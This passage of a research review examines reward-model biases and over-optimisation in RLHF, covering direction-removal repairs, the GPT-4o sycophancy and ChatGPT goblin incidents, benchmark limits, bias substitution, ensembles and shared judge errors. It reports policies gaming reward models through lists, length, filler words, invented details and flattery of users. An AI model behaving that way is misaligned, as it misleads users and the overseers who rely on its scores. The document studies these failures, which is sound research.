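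Such a correlation could reflect quality, because text typical of a good model may simply be better. But quality can't explain both DeBERTa's higher scores for text typical of the older Llama-2-7B (a correlation of 0.16) and Skywork-Llama-8B's lower scores for it (−0.21).

### Removing a direction from the model

Fein and colleagues' repair, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, works on a finished reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, its final activation. For length, Fein and colleagues average the activations for the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction in the space of activations that roughly means "more verbose". They then replace each activation h with

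h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how far the response lies along the verbose direction, and α sets the fraction of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. If the score is a weighted sum of the activation with weights w, the repair lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p), so the score changes only to the extent that it depended on that direction.

This repair largely corrected the biases involving length, uncertainty and position. AllenAI's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0 to 81.4, with almost no change on concise ones. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, as it should have, because the model couldn't solve the problems. The average penalty for hedging dropped from 22.6 points to about zero. After the repair, the reward models generally preferred the plain answer when they had ranked the answers correctly, and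 the hedged one when they hadn't. Position bias fell sharply in DeBERTa but hardly changed in some of the newer models.

The repair worked less well on sycophancy. On one set of questions, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On mathematics, AllenAI's model agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the repair. Fein and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell, from a reward model's activations, whether it was agreeing with a right or a wrong suggestion. For most of the reward models, the classifiers did little better than chance. The two kinds of agreement may look so similar inside these models that the repair can't remove one without removing the other.

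Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant, arguing that it is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture. The evidence for this is weaker, because their classifiers could partly detect style, and removing one direction brought them close to chance, much as it did for length.

The length repair lowered general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench2, averaged over the five models. It also improved response selection only slightly. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. No newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies with the repaired reward models. The effect might be larger in training, or the policy might shift to another bias, a problem described in *Reward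 Bias Substitution* (2026).

### Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

Mistaken rewards have also affected released products. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality caused the rise because it happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the pattern to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees who tested it noticed the same tendency to mention goblins.

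A more serious case came in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

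OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

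Before launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial.

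Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check. The company weighed their concerns against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let such concerns block a launch even when test results look good.

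## Can a reward model be tested and repaired until its score is trustworthy?

If the fault lies in the reward model, a developer could test and repair it, then trust its score instead of bringing in an outside judge. This would take less work than judging every policy, and it would improve training as well as evaluation. The plan works only if tests of a reward model predict how the policies trained on it turn out.

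### How a benchmark scores a reward model

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one of which is worse for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a false statement. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if it gives the better one a higher score. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right, so guessing gives 50 percent. Older test sets recorded ordinary human preferences, and disagreement between labelers capped accuracy on them at 60 to 70 percent. On RewardBench, a good reward model should be able to approach 100 percent.

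The benchmark has 358 items on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on mathematics and code. Some of the harder chat items pair a plain correct response with a polished one that answers a slightly different question. The older test sets also count towards the overall score at half weight. The best open model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. FsfairX, the reward model that preferred the invented autumn hormone, was right on 99.4 percent of the ordinary chat items but only 65.1 percent of the harder ones.

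A benchmark like this can quickly expose a bad reward model. But its responses are fixed in advance and come from other models, not the policy being trained. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which matters in training.

### Do high scores lead to good policies?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the optimised policies. For a better benchmark, they recommend that the two responses in a pair differ as little as possible except in correctness, so that a reward model can't pick the correct one by its style. They also recommend many comparisons for each prompt, across a wide range of good and bad responses from a variety of models. But benchmark designs that tracked the degree of over-optimisation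 very closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, so the researchers advise against making over-optimisation the only target.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, that accuracy has a weak positive link with policy performance and that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, describes the experiment. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and used the other reward models in turn as the gold reward. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Adding more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Varying the label noise probably made the ten reward models easier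 to rank than a developer's final candidates would be.

When reward models are closely matched, the one with the higher benchmark score can produce the worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which four reward models were each used to train a policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average performance, while one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other and each came from a single run, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

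*R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case involving two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of only producing a number. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed comparably on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, with no sign of this beforehand in the benchmark scores or the training reward.

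Better benchmarks can narrow this gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". That benchmark covers preferences that vary from person to person, and its scores correlated with results from best-of-n and PPO significantly better than other benchmarks' scores did. Its developers had to train and sample from policies to establish this.

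### Why some reward errors do no harm

One reason accuracy predicts so poorly is that it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses gain probability during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest setting, each response y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. Training changes the logit at the rate

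π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward, and V the policy's current average reward. A response gains ground if it scores above average, and it does so faster if the policy already writes it often.

Two kinds of scoring error are therefore mostly harmless. If a poor response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's starting average, training usually makes the response less likely anyway. If the policy almost never writes a response, a wrong score for it hardly affects early training. This second guarantee weakens quickly, because the probability below which an error is provably negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. It is therefore of little use to a developer who optimises hard.

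Other errors can help training. In an invented example, a policy writes a bad response 69 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and an excellent one 1 percent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about twelve times more slowly. Training with the correct rewards therefore moves the policy towards the mediocre response first. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, the mediocre response's logit falls, and the excellent one's rises at a rate of 0.0099. Shang and colleagues proved that mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so an error that steers the policy away from them can speed up progress.

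The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models, using versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by how much harm it should do to a particular policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better than plain accuracy with performance after RLHF, but the correlation could still be weak. A reward model can be harmful to one policy and harmless to another, because the effect of an error depends on how often the policy writes the misjudged response. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies can't reflect this difference.

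### What a repair can do to the policy

After finding a bias, a developer would naturally try to remove it and check that it has gone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this check can miss problems, because developers usually measure the bias on a fixed set of responses, while the repair takes effect on the responses that the policy produces after training on the repaired score. Irrelevant features tend to correlate with one another and with quality, so if the score stops rewarding length, training may push the policy toward another feature that the score still rewards.

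To classify a repair's effects, they compare a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the repaired version. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one shifted.

| | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Contaminated success |
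| True reward stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True reward falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

Over-correction may happen because the repair is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. It may instead happen because the feature carried real information, as length does when fuller answers are better, and then changing the repair's strength won't recover the loss. The outcome can also depend on the data used to build the repair, so a repair based on people's labels may work even if one based on a language model's labels doesn't.

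Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on fixed data can distinguish success, substitution and over-correction, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the data. To prove this, they kept everything the evaluator can see the same and changed only the model from which training starts.

Suppose three numbers describe each response: its length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. In the fixed data, the three features are independent and have equal variance, so the correlation between the score and the true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and the repair looks like an improvement.

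In the starting model, the features may be correlated. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the e^(r/β) formula for the ideal policy implies that removing length from the score changes the policy's averages by

change in accuracy = −(correlation of length with accuracy) / β

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β.

With β = 1, the repair can have three outcomes, depending on how length correlates with accuracy and confidence in the starting model's responses. If length correlates at −0.5 with accuracy, the repair succeeds and raises accuracy by 0.5. If the correlation is 0.5, the old reward for length had also been raising accuracy, so the repair over-corrects and lowers accuracy by 0.5. Both cases assume that confidence is unrelated to length. If length correlates at 0.1 with accuracy and −0.5 with confidence, the repair lowers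 accuracy by 0.1 and raises confidence by 0.5, which is harmful substitution. The fixed data are identical in all three cases, so every benchmark score is too. In Lamparth and colleagues' version of substitution, confidence falls, which still counts because their definition includes a shift in either direction.

The proof still applies if a benchmark adds a sycophancy section or more responses per prompt, because the new items are also fixed. Drawing the test responses from the starting model helps, because an evaluator who knows β can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy shifts toward responses that the starting model rarely produces. The theorem shows only that fixed data can fail to separate the outcomes, and the correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 suggest that such data are still informative.

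Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. A developer could then mistake the effect of weaker optimisation for the effect of removing the bias.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter policy, against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama reward model. They used GRPO, which has the policy write several responses to each prompt, here four, and favours those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

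They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which required free-form answers. For the trivia questions, the policies also output an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
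| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and left the multiple-choice results unchanged. But at the stronger setting it caused problems that those two measures did not detect and that training without the penalty had not caused. The policy's trivia accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without the penalty, while it stated slightly more confidence. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right one carried the higher confidence fell from 72 to 65 percent.

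Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Reward models already give lower scores to expressions of doubt, and these also lengthen an answer, so a length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop them. This would explain the higher confidence, but it explains the lost accuracy less well, since a confident tone doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. They didn't measure whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn its score, or whether it refused more questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a repair can worsen behavior nobody is checking, and weaker evidence that the damage came from greater reliance on confidence.

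The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the changes in confidence and accuracy at λ = 4 were too small to be clear with four seeds. The study covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

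An audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, provides independent evidence that this reward model has other weaknesses a policy could exploit. The auditors rewrote responses without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a strong language model's verdicts. Ten of the 17 features they tested raised the reward model's score even though the language model judged them negatively. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation from a named official.

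Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. They found that responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour sycophancy in some settings, although the GRPO runs showed no sign of this.

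### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs for length bias on five reward models. The first, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward across all responses and subtracts it from the scores. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. However, best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Among the 64 candidates for each prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five reward models, a preference for longer responses became a preference for shorter ones.

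The effects on the selected responses were mixed. On AlpacaEval, the repaired reward models' choices beat the original models' choices between 48.2 and 51.2 percent of the time. The rate was slightly above half for two reward models and slightly below half for two others, with no clear difference for the fifth. On school mathematics, the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The other repair, which removes a bias direction from the reward model's activations, improved the choices of four reward models on AlpacaEval, but AllenAI's repaired model won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with the original.

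Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, including both of these. For five, the best available measure of true reward fell in at least one setting, though for the two retested repairs that evidence comes from the retest. Another twelve improved the policy's measured performance, but their studies did not measure the other features needed to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen studies did not clearly test whether the repair itself improved a policy. None of the 30 studies measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

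Some of the reported gains from these repairs are large. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on extra pairs containing responses written for other prompts. This raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33 to 52 percent and made its responses shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. The policy may well be better overall, but the researchers tracked no feature of its responses except length, so we can't tell whether it also picked up a new bias.

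Repairing reward models is therefore worthwhile, but a good score on fixed data is not enough to show that the repaired reward is trustworthy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring the quality of the responses and any change in their length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can rule out substitution only for the features it tracks. It also needs a measure of quality from outside the reward model. They advise against a judge that uses the same criteria as the reward, because its verdicts would tend to follow the score being tested.

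## Why is a second reward model a poor examiner?

A second reward model used to measure a policy's quality may reward the same surface features as the one used in training, even though the policy has never trained against it. A policy that has learned to overdo those features would then score well with both.

### A small model of shared error

Suppose the training reward is q + b·f and the examiner's score is q + c·f, where q is a response's quality and f is the amount of some surface feature, such as length. The weights b and c measure how strongly each score mistakenly rewards the feature. If training changes average quality by Δq and the average amount of the feature by Δf, the average training reward changes by Δq + b·Δf and the average examiner's score by Δq + c·Δf.

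Take a policy that has become worse, with q down by 0.2 and f up by 2.

| Score | Weight on f | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Examiner with a similar bias | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Examiner with much less bias | 0.15 | +0.1 |
| Examiner with almost no bias | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Quality itself | 0 | −0.2 |

The examiner's score has the right sign only if c is below 0.2/2 = 0.1. With c = 0.15, the examiner has less than a third of the training reward's bias but still shows an improvement of 0.1 where there was a decline. Testing on more prompts makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct its sign.

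An examiner can also have large errors that do no harm here. Suppose it wrongly rewards exclamation marks with a weight of 3, but has no bias towards f. If the policy uses no more exclamation marks than before, the examiner's score changes by −0.2, which is correct. On a benchmark of ordinary responses, this examiner might look worse than the one with c = 0.4.

Comparing the two scores doesn't reveal how much error they share. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, they differ by 0.1·f. A developer would see the same numbers if true quality were q + 0.4·f, in which case the examiner would be perfect and the policy really would have improved by 0.6. More generally, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that the scores of any number of evaluators cannot identify an error they all share without further assumptions or an outside measure of quality.

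### Twenty-five versions of one reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much error real reward models share. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies differed only in their random seed, which set each copy's initial parameters and its sample of web text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for an assistant's replies. In the third, the reward was a classifier's estimate of whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

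The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The accuracy of the largest ones on Reddit summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher on average than an unselected summary. Reward models that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning seed scored the same summaries 1.96 higher, or 89 percent of that gain. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored them 1.68 higher, or 76 percent. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from errors specific to one pretraining run or one round of fine-tuning. The rest is a mixture of real improvement and shared error, which can't be separated using these scores.

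Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The pairs disagreed more as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs.

This disagreement suggests combining several reward models into an ensemble, so that a response can't win by exploiting just one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models. In some, the members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, and in others each member came from a different pretraining run. A reward model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small term to the loss that pulled the two scores in each training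 pair towards a sum of zero.

The table shows win rates against the starting model's responses for the largest reward models. The ensembles averaged their members' scores. The researchers used T5-XXL, the larger reward model reserved for evaluation, as the judge.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
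| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

More conservative ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, made little difference and were usually slightly worse. They were slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries.

### Exploits that every member rewards

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. If five reward models wrongly give the feature f weights between 0.4 and 0.6, their average still gives it about 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors in 770-million-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs by comparing the trained policies' outputs with the preference data.

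The assistant learned to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data, but after reinforcement learning their share rose to roughly 50 percent with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. The Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage copied word for word from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the data. The news summaries, which were rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with very little information is unlikely to contradict the article, and every member of the ensemble rewarded such summaries.

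Eisenstein and colleagues base their explanation on earlier research on ensembles. An ensemble's members tend to disagree about close calls, so their disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation pushes the policy into those regions.

A reward model held back for evaluation has the same problem if it was trained in the same way as the ensemble's members, on similar data. It would also have given high scores to the lists and the long summaries.

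### The examiner that had not seen the preference data

The case for a prompted judge rests on a comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues, who used two models to evaluate policies trained with reinforcement learning. One was a T5-XXL reward model trained on the same preference data as the rewards used in training. The other was PaLM 2-Large, which judged from a prompt and had not been trained on that data.

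T5-XXL's scores showed almost no over-optimisation with the largest training reward models. The researchers trained a separate policy at each strength of the KL penalty, β. For Reddit summaries with a single reward model, the average T5-XXL score rose from 0.79 to 1.59 and then 1.73 as β fell from 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01. Each weakening of the penalty raised the score across both preference tasks and every kind of ensemble, except for assistant replies with single reward models, where the score fell from 2.32 to 2.25 at the weakest penalty. A developer with only these figures would conclude that it was safe to optimise hard.

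When PaLM 2-Large was the judge, win rates fell as policies moved further from the starting model, revealing more reward hacking than a second reward model did. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned evaluator can "overestimate performance when trained on the same preference data" as the reward models used in training.

Like the same-data examiner, PaLM 2-Large gave ensembles higher win rates than single reward models, and with best-of-64 on summaries it significantly preferred the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. The same-data examiner was therefore a reasonable guide to which training method was better, perhaps because its bias raised the scores of all the methods, but it was a worse guide to when optimisation had gone too far.

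T5-XXL could detect severe failures. When policies were trained against single reward models of 220 million parameters, its score for assistant replies fell from 1.43 at β = 0.1 to −0.35 at β = 0.025. Small reward models make many errors that a larger one doesn't share, and their policies exploit those errors. A fall in the score from an examiner trained on the same data is stronger evidence than a rise. If the examiner mistakenly rewards features that training increased, it overrates the policy, so when its score falls, quality has fallen by even more.

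PaLM 2-Large had not seen the preference data, but it also differed from T5-XXL in its size, pretraining, instruction tuning and way of comparing two responses side by side. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2-Large only with the largest reward models, because of the computation required, and collected no human labels on the disputed policies. They relied on earlier evidence that this style of judging correlates well with human judgments. The experiment is still good evidence that an examiner trained on the same data as the reward model can miss over-optimisation.

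### Why another study was more hopeful about ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five that differed only in fine-tuning seed. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

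An ensemble of reward models can combine its members' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In best-of-n experiments with up to 12,500 samples, taking the lowest score or penalising variance practically eliminated over-optimisation. The final gold score was about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one member's excessive score can raise the average.

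With PPO, the conservative ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The experiments by Coste and colleagues differ from those by Eisenstein and colleagues mainly in what counts as an error. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, and the proxies learn from labels that it produced. If the gold model mistakenly rewards long answers, the proxies learn to do so too, and the experiment counts the longer answers as better. The ensembles had to deal only with their members' mistakes in imitating the gold model. The flipped labels added errors, but random flips don't consistently favour lists, length or any other feature, as human preferences can. People slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and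 the policy trained with an ensemble that had learned from their choices greatly exaggerated both.

Coste and colleagues also generally ran PPO for only 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues ran it for 20,000 on the two preference tasks, so that each policy came close to the best it could do at its KL penalty. A shorter run may stop before the policy has found an exploit. Both studies support using an ensemble as a training reward, since it beat a single reward model in each. Only the work on human preferences tested whether agreement between reward models meant that a response was good, and it found that it did not.

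### Different comparisons from the same labelers

A developer could instead hold back some of the preference data and train the examiner on that. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half, trained reward models on each half, optimised policies against one set of models and scored them with the other. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the examiner's score lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

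The gap shows that the policies had exploited errors specific to one half of the data, but errors common to both halves leave no gap. If labelers choose the longer answer slightly too often, they do so in both halves, and b and c come out much the same. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive for this reason, warning of "correlated robustness failures". People who compared versions of their later policies found that the policies had improved, but the ratings did not match the reward models' predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two sets of reward models shared their pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

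In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) proposed improving reward models by generating extra training pairs, each made up of the best and worst of 64 responses according to an existing preference model. They argued against measuring success with the reward model being optimised, and used two other examiners. One was a separate model, the Autorater, which they trained on human data reserved for testing. The other was GPT-4, which they prompted with a few worked examples to compare responses.

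The Autorater is an intermediate solution. It avoids errors that come from a particular sample of comparisons, but it learned from the same labeling process, and in two of the three tasks the training reward was also a T5 model. In those two tasks, GPT-4 shares neither the labeling process nor the model family with the training reward, but in the third its ratings supplied the preference data. Pace and colleagues used PaLM 2 to label the training data for a rival method that needed a language model to do so, to avoid optimizing for the model that did the judging.

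### What later work has added

Researchers still use examiners trained on the same data as the reward models they check. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained policies against reward models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same preferences, in place of human judgment. When they used an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model for training, the examiner's score rose early and then collapsed, which is convincing evidence of over-optimisation. Their own method merges several specialised parts into one reward model. Policies trained with it kept much higher scores after a smaller decline, but this is weaker evidence of success because the examiner may share the merged model's remaining errors. Fu and Xue also reported comparisons by a prompted model, GPT-4.1 nano.

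Retraining a reward model on its known errors doesn't make it safe either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write stories and another to reply to counselling patients. The reward kept rising in both runs, while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60 percent of the counselling replies began with "Okay". The researchers had a language model look for such patterns during training and retrained a reward model on the ones it found, but policies still exploited the retrained model.

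Other research has traced some of the errors that reward models share to the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The original language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training.

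To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models with the same base can therefore share errors that new preference data would not remove. The growth of lists may be an example, since the preference data did not favor lists.

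Choosing an examiner from another model family should reduce the overlap, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The gain from adding evaluators depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors. If all of them have errors of the same size, J evaluators are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7 and no number of them is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four learned evaluators was worth only about 1.5. This may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, and they proved that noise in such a yardstick looks exactly like error shared by the whole panel.

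Prompted language models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run that used the average verdict of four language models from different developers as the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single model, but the run still collapsed late in training, as it had with one model.

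An examiner with different errors must also be good at recognising quality. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores that two evaluators from different model families gave to the same responses. The rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one evaluator scored highly tended to get low scores from the other. At least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

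## How does a larger zero-shot judge work, and what does each of its properties add?

Researchers who want a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's often use a larger language model and tell it in a prompt what to judge. Wang and colleagues, for example, used one to test a change to the training reward, and published both the prompt and the voting procedure.

### One evaluation, step by step

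Wang and colleagues trained policies to be more helpful or more harmless, using about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For each goal, they used half of the training data to train a T5 reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was PaLM 2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on responses that people had preferred, then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several strengths of the KL penalty.

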